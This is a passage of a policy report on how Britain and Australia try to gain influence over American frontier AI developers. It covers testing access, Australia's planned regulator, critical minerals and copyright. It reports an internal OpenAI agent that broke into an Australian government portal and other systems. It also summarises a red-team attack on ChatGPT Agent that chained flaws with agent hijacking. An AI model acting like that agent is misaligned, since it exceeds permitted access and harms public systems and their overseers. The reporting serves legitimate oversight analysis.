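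A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, which is a sensible precaution with models this good at hacking. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. That description may be true if American agencies had finished with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before the British started, but British officials clearly saw the request as a change.

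The request was only about who went first, but the time before a launch is so short that the order can decide whether the British test before release at all. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release and delivered its final report only four days before (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). If a developer allows three weeks for outside tests and American agencies use all of them, the British team starts after the launch. The developer can still repair any faults the team finds, but customers use the faulty version in the meantime.

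### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request after private lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the decision restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. The minister also credited a recent AI summit of ministers and technology executives, which involved King Charles.

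British lobbying is the only publicly reported reason for the reversal, and British ministers clearly benefit from that explanation. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If Britain offered something in return, neither government has disclosed it.

Other explanations fit the dates about as well. American agencies may have finished checking the models they were worried about, which would have made the request unnecessary. The administration may also have become more supportive of safety work, since its new AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Narayan's lobbying probably helped, because the reversal specifically addressed a British complaint, but nobody outside the two governments can tell how much.

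The institute has since tested at least one newer OpenAI model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, and the institute's summary does not date the tests, so they may have come before or after the release. There is no similar public evidence about Anthropic's models since the reversal.

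Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, the minister told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The American testers' agreements

CAISI has agreements with five American developers. Its predecessor signed those with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and the Trump administration has since renegotiated both. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined shortly before the executive order of June 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do related research. The UK's arrangements with the same five companies are less uniform, judging by Beaumont's review and the AI Security Institute's *Updates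 on AISI's work*.

| Developer | Arrangement with Britain | Arrangement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government memorandum, with a commitment to work with UK AISI | 2024 agreement, renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Government memorandum, with a commitment to work with UK AISI | 2024 agreement, renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum, December 2025 | New testing agreement |
| Microsoft | Partnership on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, May 2026 | New testing agreement |
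| xAI | None in UK AISI's published updates | New testing agreement |

On paper, the American agreements are not much stronger than the British ones, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which in June used a single letter to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. A company deciding whether to respond to CAISI will remember that. Britain has no comparable power over an American developer.

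CAISI is also good at this kind of testing. In July 2025 its staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought attackers could not use the flaws, but they then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

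Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. It has probably also had steadier leadership, since CAISI reportedly pushed out one director, a former Anthropic employee, after four days. The British institute also publishes on a wide range of subjects, from persuasion to whether a model would sabotage safety research. CAISI evidently finds it useful, since the two have often worked together, most recently in July on a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

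But the United States could remove these advantages by spending more. £66 million is a small sum for Washington, and American agencies have their own classified expertise. The UK institute's only lasting advantage over CAISI is that its judgements come from outside the US government. A hospital in Melbourne might trust British findings about an American model more than American findings, particularly while Washington is promoting American AI abroad. *Brokerage in the Black Box* predicts that technically capable third countries will gain influence in roughly this way. So far, though, there is little sign that developers will delay a launch to get a second government's opinion.

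### Leverage or a free service

Merchant's criteria for a supply asset, set out earlier, also apply to testing skill. Developers can release a model without the institute's testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, so the service is not critical. It also has substitutes, such as the private group SecureBio. Its early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that one variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio had obtained the same kind of change as the British government did in 2025.

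The institute's best claim to influence is that few teams combine this much technical skill with access to government secrets. Even that advantage may shrink, partly because the institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments and companies now use. Sharing Inspect is good for safety and for Britain's reputation, but it also makes the institute easier to replace.

Britain could not credibly threaten to stop testing, either. The government would lose its early view of the models, while the developer would lose free expert advice and some good publicity. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* already calls for the US federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI.

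After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testing institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, tied access to an unrelated issue, suggesting that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

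McBride's figure of two years may be too pessimistic, since Britain recovered its access within weeks. The institute gives Britain influence because a company that receives a convincing report of a serious flaw has strong reasons to fix it. But this influence depends on the testers being right about the flaw and on the company continuing to give them access. Britain can't use it to obtain something that the developer or Washington doesn't want to give, so it is closer to a service than to leverage in the sense used here.

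### Compulsory testing and the risk of delay

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies volunteering their models, and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The case for a mandate is that companies with an alarming model or a tight launch date have the strongest reasons to skip a voluntary test. Officials may also soften their criticism if they fear losing access to the next model. A law would remove both problems and treat every developer alike, including those that have never signed an agreement with Britain.

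The main difficulty is that British law can control what a company sells in Britain but has much less power over what it does in California. A developer facing a compulsory test could launch everywhere else first. British businesses would then wait for a tool that their foreign competitors already had, and users elsewhere would get the untested version. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first, which shows that a staggered launch is practical. A law meant to secure level 3 influence could change only the date of the British launch, which is level 2.

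How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. SecureBio finished its work in under three weeks, and most British companies could wait that long for a new chatbot. The wait would be more serious for a bank that needed the model to find flaws before attackers did. A law could allow for this by letting defenders use a model while the tests continued, or by covering only the few models with the most dangerous abilities. If several large markets required the same test, developers would also find it harder to leave Britain until last, because delaying release in all those markets would postpone much more revenue.

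The US government is a bigger obstacle than the developers. If Britain had required a test before release in September, while the White House was asking companies to keep their models away from British testers, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments by not selling the model in Britain. A company that depends on the US government's goodwill would probably have done that. Compulsory testing is a reasonable way to deal with a reluctant company, but it works poorly when the company's own government has told it not to cooperate.

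Legal duties are also a poor way to get the kind of help that made the 2025 tests useful. A statute can require a developer to supply a model and certain documents, but it is much harder to require weekly meetings, custom versions and engineers who answer questions frankly. A resentful company could comply with the law while providing far less. The best arrangement might be a legal minimum plus voluntary cooperation, although some companies would probably do only the minimum.

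The British government has not gone that far. Narayan planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But the legal changes the Telegraph expected the minister to announce would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity suppliers, to report AI-related security breaches. The changes would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to submit a model for testing.

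## Australia's planned rules for frontier developers after an OpenAI agent's breach

Australia plans to make independent evaluation of AI models compulsory, whereas Britain relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. The plan would also impose several other duties on developers and create a regulator that can fine companies that don't comply. The government does not expect to introduce a bill until 2027. It announced the plan after an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website and the company took almost three months to tell the Australians.

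### The breach and the email

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

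The agent took both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The company found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials. The information it took is now public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, though the agent also got into three other systems that month, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

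OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, through an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff found the email in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the first twelve weeks of the delay and the government for the rest.

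The government disclosed the breach in late September, and Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

### What the government's review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a separate rapid review with the cyber and AI agencies. On 10 November the government released only the recommendations, but PM&C has since published the report. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but calls the company's later cooperation constructive.

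The review also criticises the government for being slow to consider what the breach meant for policy. Officials were slow because their procedures for cyber incidents were built around malicious hackers, and because they were unsure whether an AI agent acting on its own was anything new. PM&C expects more incidents of this kind, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed similar ones outside Australia.

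The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but some commit it only to considering new measures. Under the third, it agreed to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Under the fourth, it agreed to "explore" legal protection for developers that report incidents or near misses, modelled on an existing rule that limits how cyber agencies can use what a hacked company tells them. Under the eighth, departments are to look at criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and at a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

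The recommendation most directly relevant to middle-power influence is the second, that the government keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia so that it can "maximise leverage" with them.

### From data centres to frontier models

The Australian government was planning AI legislation before the public row over the breach. On 15 July it announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and established an Office of AI inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design them. The announcement, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), deals mostly with large data centres. Their owners would have to pay for new power supply and grid connections, reduce their demand when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. The government also promised artists control over whether developers train on their work, and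 it expects parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027.

The July announcement included very little about how developers build or test their models. The Attorney-General's Department separately published a set of consumer priorities, including a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to design their products for safety. On 10 November, Albanese announced duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them.

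| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Office of AI | Operating since 15 July |
| Duties on frontier developers | Announced, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| AI safety regulator | Announced, not yet established |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Departments are considering options |
| Under-16 social media ban | Law, enforced since December 2025 |

### The proposed duties

The rules would bind every frontier AI company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is too vague for a statute. "Operating in Australia" also needs a definition. OpenAI clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the phrase covers a Chinese developer that has no Australian office or customers but publishes a model's weights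 for Australians to download.

The first duty would require companies to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment. This could be the most demanding duty, because it covers models that are still in training. The government has not said which controls it would require. They might include isolating agents from the internet during tests, keeping usable logs of their actions, or protecting model weights from theft.

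The second duty is to identify and manage serious risks. Companies would also have to publish a safety and security framework that explains which dangers they test for and how they respond. The leading American developers already publish documents like this, so this requirement would change little for them unless the regulator could also punish them for ignoring their own framework.

Third, companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A company might therefore have to report an agent that escaped a test even if it did no damage. The plan does not yet set a deadline.

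Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Richard Marles defended this as part of better risk management. But the government has not said who would do the testing, whether it would happen before release, or whether testers would get versions with the safeguards removed, which the British team found very useful.

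Australia would also need enough skilled testers. ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* reports that attendees at an Australian AI safety forum strongly supported a much larger budget for the country's AI Safety Institute. Accepting British or American test results might be cheapest. Those tests would count as "independent", but Australia would then be requiring tests that mostly happen already.

Finally, companies would have to adapt as the standards change. Penalties would be financial and "significant", but the government has not given a figure.

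### The June breach under the new rules

If parliament had passed the law before June 2026 with a 72-hour reporting deadline (an invented figure), OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator that one of its agents had entered government systems without permission, which systems it had entered and what it had taken. The due date would have depended on when the 72 hours began.

If the reporting period starts at the breach, the report would have been due on 22 June, when OpenAI apparently didn't know that anything had happened. If it starts when the company finds out, the report would have been due by 15 August. The regulator would then have heard 26 days before Services Australia received the email, and the prime minister's office could have known about five weeks earlier than it did. That would be a real improvement, but almost eight weeks of delay would remain, because that time passed before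 OpenAI's first known record of the incident.

A notification deadline that starts on discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found this one by reviewing old runs, and a less careful developer might never have had anything to report. The duty to maintain security controls would therefore matter more than the duty to notify. The regulator could ask why an agent without the usual safeguards was able to reach outside systems, and why nobody stopped it at the time.

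OpenAI would probably argue that a research run on its own computers was not part of its Australian operations. The bill would defeat that argument only if it covered everything a company does once it sells in Australia, or at least anything that affects Australian systems. Independent evaluation would have caught the problem only if evaluators could examine internal models, since this agent was never on sale. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the new rules. It is also unclear whether the incident broke any existing Australian law.

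The inquiry's recommendations also conflict with each other. Protecting companies that report would encourage OpenAI to come forward quickly, but under a "failure to prevent" offence the same report could start a criminal case against it. The government could reconcile the two by barring prosecutors from using prompt reports as evidence, though it would have to explain to voters why a company that reported promptly had escaped punishment.

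### Fining a company in San Francisco

The regulator could investigate OpenAI and seek a fine, but collecting the money might be difficult because American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines. Australia would have to rely on what a company has or wants in the country, such as local bank accounts, paying customers, government contracts and permission to build.

The size of the fine is another problem. AI researcher Toby Walsh says AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. The largest fine under Australia's social media ban is A$49.5 million. The ADM+S Centre reports that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which means it spent more than the maximum fine each day. Criminal liability would worry executives more, but only if they came to Australia or an American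 court agreed to extradite them.

The most powerful sanction would be to stop a company from selling in Australia. That threat may not be very credible, because it would take away a tool that Australian businesses and public services use every day, while the developer would lose a market of about 28 million people, roughly a twelfth of the American population. The regulator could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as excluding a company from government contracts until it handed over its logs.

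OpenAI is also involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, and the review encourages officials to work with a taskforce that the company has set up for Australia. Anthropic is looking at Australian data centres too, but has said that its investment depends on certainty about copyright, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Developers can therefore use such projects to bargain with Canberra. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment. Albanese argues that clear rules attract investors.

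The inquiry's idea of attracting research to Australia would partly solve the enforcement problem, because the regulator could question a Sydney laboratory's staff and demand its records. A data centre would help less, since the people who decide how to test a model may never visit it.

### What the social media ban shows

Australia has already imposed an unpopular rule on large American technology companies. Since December 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has enforced a ban on under-16s holding accounts on popular social media platforms. The ban initially covered ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and none of them left Australia over it. In January 2026 the commissioner reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Reddit challenged the law in court but complied in the meantime.

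The number of accounts overstates compliance. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or unused, and the total leaves out children who successfully lied about their age. The figure is good evidence that foreign companies will change a product for a market of Australia's size, but much weaker evidence that the change achieved its purpose.

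Rules for frontier developers would be harder to enforce than the social media ban. An official can check the ban by trying to open an account as a 14-year-old, but has no similar way to check how OpenAI supervises agents in training. The ban also required platforms to give up only their child users in Australia, whereas a developer cannot run a separate, better-supervised training process for Australians.

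Australia has tried to make a platform go further than that. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and X blocked it only for users in Australia. The commissioner wanted it hidden worldwide but dropped the case after the Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order requiring this.

### American retaliation and withheld models

The United States has used trade pressure to change another country's technology policy. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Australia also depends on the United States for its defence, so it would find a similar threat hard to ignore.

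A threat is probably more likely over some duties than others. Incident reporting should cause little trouble, because in October the Trump administration announced its own requirement for developers to report security incidents. Independent evaluation is riskier because, given its September request about British testers, the White House might object to an Australian law that demanded the same access.

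Technology companies have withheld services from Australia before. Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week in February 2021, and restored it after the government agreed to amend a bill that would make platforms pay publishers. Google has warned that a separate internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail, according to a headline alongside iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Such warnings are a poor guide to what happens once a bill passes, because companies have an incentive to make them while it can be amended.

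Developers seem unlikely to withdraw from Australia completely, because most of the duties would cost them little. They already have to prepare similar material under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which they have more reason to follow because the EU market is much larger. A delay of weeks or months for the most powerful models is more plausible, particularly if Australia insists on testing them itself before release. Australia would then be accepting worse access (level 1) to gain influence over safety.

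### How far the rules could reach

Australia can almost certainly achieve level 2 influence within its own borders. The regulator could require a reachable local contact, a published framework and prompt reports. After September, even the local contact alone would be useful.

But the June breach was a level 3 problem. An unreleased model reached Australian systems over the internet, and it could have done so even if OpenAI had never had an Australian customer. Only better controls in OpenAI's research would have prevented it, and those controls would protect every other country too. The proposed duty on security during development is aimed at this problem, but Australia probably can't enforce it alone against a reluctant company. It would have a better chance if the EU or the United States required the same controls, or if the developer had important research staff in Australia.

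The plan would not limit the size of a training run or stop a developer from building a more capable model, so it is not an attempt at level 4. The government is trying to attract more AI training to Australia, and the Office of AI is responsible for both writing the standards and, in the words of PM&C's *Office of AI*, helping to "unlock AI training in Australia".

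## Australia's bid for access: minerals, data centres and copyright

Australia wants to attract frontier developers as well as regulate them. On 18 September 2026, officials told a parliamentary inquiry that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to train their models in Australia, and that the government would gain "access and influence" if they did. In return, Australia can offer minerals, land, solar power and a close alliance with the United States. It can also offer a change to its copyright law, which the developers have asked for.

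### What officials want

The officials who gave evidence had different aims. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, said ASD already had the most advanced models available. But this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", so Bradshaw wanted companies to host models in Australia as a backup. Bradshaw also suggested the government could force companies that train in Australia to let the government test new models early and propose safety improvements. ASD currently learns about AI agents that misbehave or escape "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations".

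Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI and information officer, said the military could not depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the computing, software, data and decision-making all in Australia.

The phrase "access and influence" came from Cameron Gifford of the prime minister's department (PM&C), who was talking about companies that train their models in Australia. Gifford expected law enforcement to be able to talk to these companies more easily when misuse of a model put Australian lives at risk. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department said local training would give the government more control over how developers compensate Australian authors and artists.

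Only some of these aims require training in Australia. Bradshaw's backup and Crozier's military systems need finished models running on local computers. If a ship's anchor cut an undersea cable, a model running in Canberra would keep working whether its developer had trained it in Sydney or Texas. Local hosting would help much less against an order from Washington like the one in June. Training there matters more for early testing and payments to artists, where the government hopes a company with a large investment in Australia will be more cooperative.

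Parts of the government also disagree about how urgently they need the best models. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the Department of Home Affairs told government agencies they could stay protected without the most advanced models if they applied existing security measures. This advice is compatible with Bradshaw's view if ASD uses the strongest models to find new flaws and ordinary agencies fix them.

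### What Australia has obtained

So far, Australia has obtained mostly statements of intent and deals between companies. The table relies mainly on Merchant's August 2026 report.

| Arrangement | What it covers | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with Anthropic | Safety work, sharing economic data, forecasting infrastructure needs | Statement of intent |
| Mythos for cyber defence | Use of a restricted model | Depends on Anthropic and Washington |
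| Memorandum with Microsoft | Continued investment in AI and cloud services | Statement of intent |
| OpenAI and NEXTDC | A$7 billion data centre partnership | Agreement between companies |
| Expectations of data centres | Conditions the government considers when approving projects | Not yet law |
| Technology Prosperity Deal with the US | Cooperation on critical and emerging technology | Still under negotiation in August 2026 |

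The memorandum with Anthropic was Australia's first with an AI developer. Britain's memoranda go further because they commit developers to deploying AI within government, but they don't guarantee that ordinary British businesses will get new models at the same time as American businesses.

The most useful item on the list is access to Mythos, which came through Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing. ASD can now use a model that most of the world cannot, but Bradshaw's evidence gives little reason to think Australia could keep that access if Anthropic or Washington objected.

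The investments bring data centres to Australia but don't give it control of the models. NEXTDC, an Australian company, owns the data centre in its partnership with OpenAI, but OpenAI's models will run there on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. The government will similarly depend on Amazon, which will operate an A$2 billion cloud platform for Top Secret material. The platform should open in 2027, and Australia has no alternative at that level of classification.

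Microsoft was the first large cloud company to formally align with the government's Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers. The document already gives Australia leverage, since a company that ignores it risks a slower or less favourable approval. The government plans to incorporate the Expectations into the mandatory Australian Standards for AI. But the Expectations don't yet require a company to reserve computing capacity for sensitive Australian work, keep it running in a crisis or limit its price.

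In October 2025, Trump and Albanese agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal. The United States already has such deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Merchant warns that the British deal depended on progress in unrelated trade disputes, which allowed Washington to suspend it as a punishment. A similar condition in an Australian deal would let the United States use AI cooperation as leverage.

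### Managed dependence

Merchant argues that Australia should negotiate explicitly for access to frontier AI instead of relying on the market and the alliance. This approach, "managed dependence", means accepting reliance on foreign models while negotiating terms that make a cut-off less likely and less harmful. Australia would seek access to models as capable as those available inside the United States, and reliable American computing services on Australian soil for sensitive work.

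Australia would pursue these aims in three negotiations. It would seek an exemption from US export controls on frontier models. It would ask developers to promise prompt access to new releases, versions that can run on classified networks, and fair treatment of ordinary Australian customers, including a price ceiling. It would offer cloud companies planning approvals and grid connections in exchange for agreed terms on capacity, continuity and price. Together, these agreements would make cutting Australia off more embarrassing for Washington and more expensive for the companies.

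The exemption would be the most valuable of these promises, because the June directive treated Australians like any other foreigners. AUKUS provides a precedent, since under it the United States judged Australia's export controls comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences. But defence equipment has relatively few buyers, while a popular model can have millions of users, so Washington might worry more about adversaries getting access through Australia. Washington would also be giving up a power it had used only two months before Merchant's report.

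Local technology companies are less willing to accept dependence. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that the companies told a Senate committee in October not to rely solely on American companies training in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from Australian firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

Merchant expects access promises to last only if breaking them would hurt the United States. That depends on whether an Australian asset meets the earlier tests of being critical, hard to substitute and scarce.

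### Rare earths and gallium

Neodymium and praseodymium are rare earths used in magnets, including those in data centre equipment, and manufacturers use gallium to make some semiconductors. Australia mines a lot of ore, but manufacturers need the processed material, and China controls about 90% of rare earth processing and 98% of gallium production. Merchant therefore measures Australia's position by its share of the supply from outside China.

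| Processed mineral | Australia's projected share of supply outside China | Projected for |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | about 68% | 2030 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | about 40% | 2030 |
| Gallium, from Wagerup only | about 32% | 2028–29 |
| Gallium, if Pinjarra is added | about 55% | 2028–29 |
| Lithium | about 14% | 2030 |

Merchant thinks only neodymium and praseodymium are scarce enough to provide leverage now. Gallium could join them if Alcoa starts extracting it at both its Wagerup and Pinjarra refineries in Western Australia. Pinjarra would first need a secure supply of ore, which depends on state and federal environment ministers approving the Huntly mine.

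These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. The gallium figure includes 100 tonnes a year from Wagerup, but the target for Wagerup's first phase is only 60. If output there stayed at 60 tonnes and the other producers met their targets, Australia's share would be about 22%. The 68% figure also includes Australian-owned production and material of Australian origin, so some of the processing may happen in other countries.

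Rare earths meet the substitution test fairly well, since Merchant sees no near-term way to do without them at scale. They do less well on scarcity if the United States can still buy from China. Merchant expects China to supply 60–70% of the world's processed neodymium and praseodymium in 2030, which would leave Australia with 20–27%. Australia's leverage would therefore be greatest during a Chinese export ban, like the one on gallium in December 2024, or if cheap Chinese supply drove other producers out of business. Australia's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve is meant to help with both problems by guaranteeing a minimum price to keep Australian plants open and buying minerals to direct to allied customers.

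Minerals matter much more to Washington than to Anthropic or OpenAI, which don't buy gallium. Merchant thinks minerals got Australia into negotiations, because Trump and Albanese agreed on a minerals framework at the same meeting that produced the planned technology deal. They also reaffirmed AUKUS there, so it's hard to tell how much the minerals contributed. Less than eight months later, the June directive made no exception for Australia.

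Australia would also find it hard to withhold gallium from the United States. Alcoa is an American company, and the US and Japanese governments are backing the Wagerup project. Their involvement makes the plant more likely to succeed but gives them a say in where the gallium goes.

### Data centres for running and training models

Australian data centres that run finished models are easy to replace. American cloud companies have disclosed planned investments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia, which gives Australia 23% of the three-country total. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host substantial facilities. If Australia asked for too much, a company could serve many of its Asian customers from another country. It would still need some capacity in Australia for government work that must stay there, which gives the government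 a little leverage as a customer.

Merchant sees a better opportunity in training AI models, which takes enormous amounts of power. The computing used in frontier training doubles about every six months. Australia has strong sunlight for solar farms and room to build them away from crowded city grids. The United States trusts Australia, where it already uses the Pine Gap intelligence base. Australian law requires data centre operators to report security incidents and allows the government to intervene in serious ones, while American security expectations are largely voluntary.

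Trust matters because a model can develop dangerous abilities during training, before anyone has tested it. Merchant therefore compares Australia mainly with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain has expensive electricity and little suitable land, and New Zealand has limited generating capacity, which leaves Canada as the closest rival.

This comparison probably overstates how scarce sites like Australia's are. American companies can still build at home, even if they have to wait for power, and the Gulf states are competing for large AI data centres. Australia's conditions could also put developers off. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) reports that large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they use. That would protect households from higher bills, but it would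 make Australian sites more expensive unless developers already planned to build their own solar or wind farms.

Merchant argues that the first country to become a training hub could hold its position for decades. Land, substations and power lines last that long, but a site's share of frontier training could shrink quickly. If computing needs keep doubling every six months, a data centre large enough for the biggest training run in 2028 could handle only a sixteenth of the biggest run in 2030. The developer would have to keep adding capacity, and it could build that capacity in another country, such as Canada.

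### Testing models for national security

Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year. Canada's has C$10 million (A$11 million), while Britain's has £66 million (A$132 million), almost 18 times the Australian budget. An international network of government testing institutes now has ten members, and private testing is growing too. General model testing is therefore not scarce, and developers do not particularly need Australia for it.

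Merchant proposes that the institute concentrate on national security, where secret intelligence about adversaries is useful and Five Eyes members can share it. The Australian Signals Directorate could help, because a A$9.9 billion, ten-year programme is expanding its cyber skills. Australia could also organise joint Five Eyes tests of powerful open models, drawing on its knowledge of China and Southeast Asia.

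This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it provides only modest leverage. The United States could do the same work itself, and the British institute's difficulties in September show that even a skilled Five Eyes partner can lose priority. Bradshaw's complaint about learning of AI incidents from the media suggests that developers do not yet treat ASD as an essential partner.

A local industry for training AI models might help the institute recruit. Helen Wilson of the industry department told the inquiry that the institute had already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley, and that attracting model training to Australia would bring more home.

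### Why copyright stands in the way

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of books, articles, songs and other works. Australian law allows copying without permission only for particular purposes, such as private study or news reporting. It has no general exception like "fair use", which developers rely on in the United States. Because copyright law usually applies where the copying takes place, a company can face less legal risk copying an Australian novel in Virginia than in Sydney.

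Priestley called copyright the developers' "key concern" about training in Australia. The present law therefore keeps training out of the country, but developers still use Australian work to train models elsewhere. Priestley told the inquiry that Australian rights holders have "very limited control and payment" when developers use their work, and expected the government to have more say over payment if training moved to Australia.

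In October 2025 the government ruled out the simplest change, a text and data mining exception, which would let companies copy works for computer analysis without permission. It repeated this position in April 2026, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). By July the developers had made a larger offer. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reports that a politician called the proposal a "dirty deal", and Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reports that the governing Labor Party was split. Anthropic was also said to be offering a pool of money for creators if it could make overall deals with them through a simple system, according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026).

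On 15 July Albanese promised that no company would train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over its price. But documents tabled in parliament in September showed that the government was considering letting developers use copyrighted Australian material if they signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders. That month, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) also opened a public consultation on AI training and large data centres.

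### Three ways to pay creators

The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other creative groups, wrote to Albanese on 2 November and named three options it understood the government was considering. The government has not published draft legislation, so the details below describe how such schemes usually work.

- Under a statutory licence, the law gives developers permission and they pay a fee. A novelist would receive money but could not refuse.
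- Under an extended collective licence, an organisation representing many authors negotiates a deal that also covers authors who never joined it. The novelist could usually opt out, but would have to know about the deal first.
- Under a licensing quota, a developer would have to sign deals with enough rights holders. If this then allowed it to use everyone else's work, a novelist without a deal might get nothing.

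An extended collective licence with an easy way to opt out comes closest to keeping Albanese's promise. A statutory licence gives artists no control over whether developers use their work, and a quota might give control only to the publishers and record companies large enough to get a deal.

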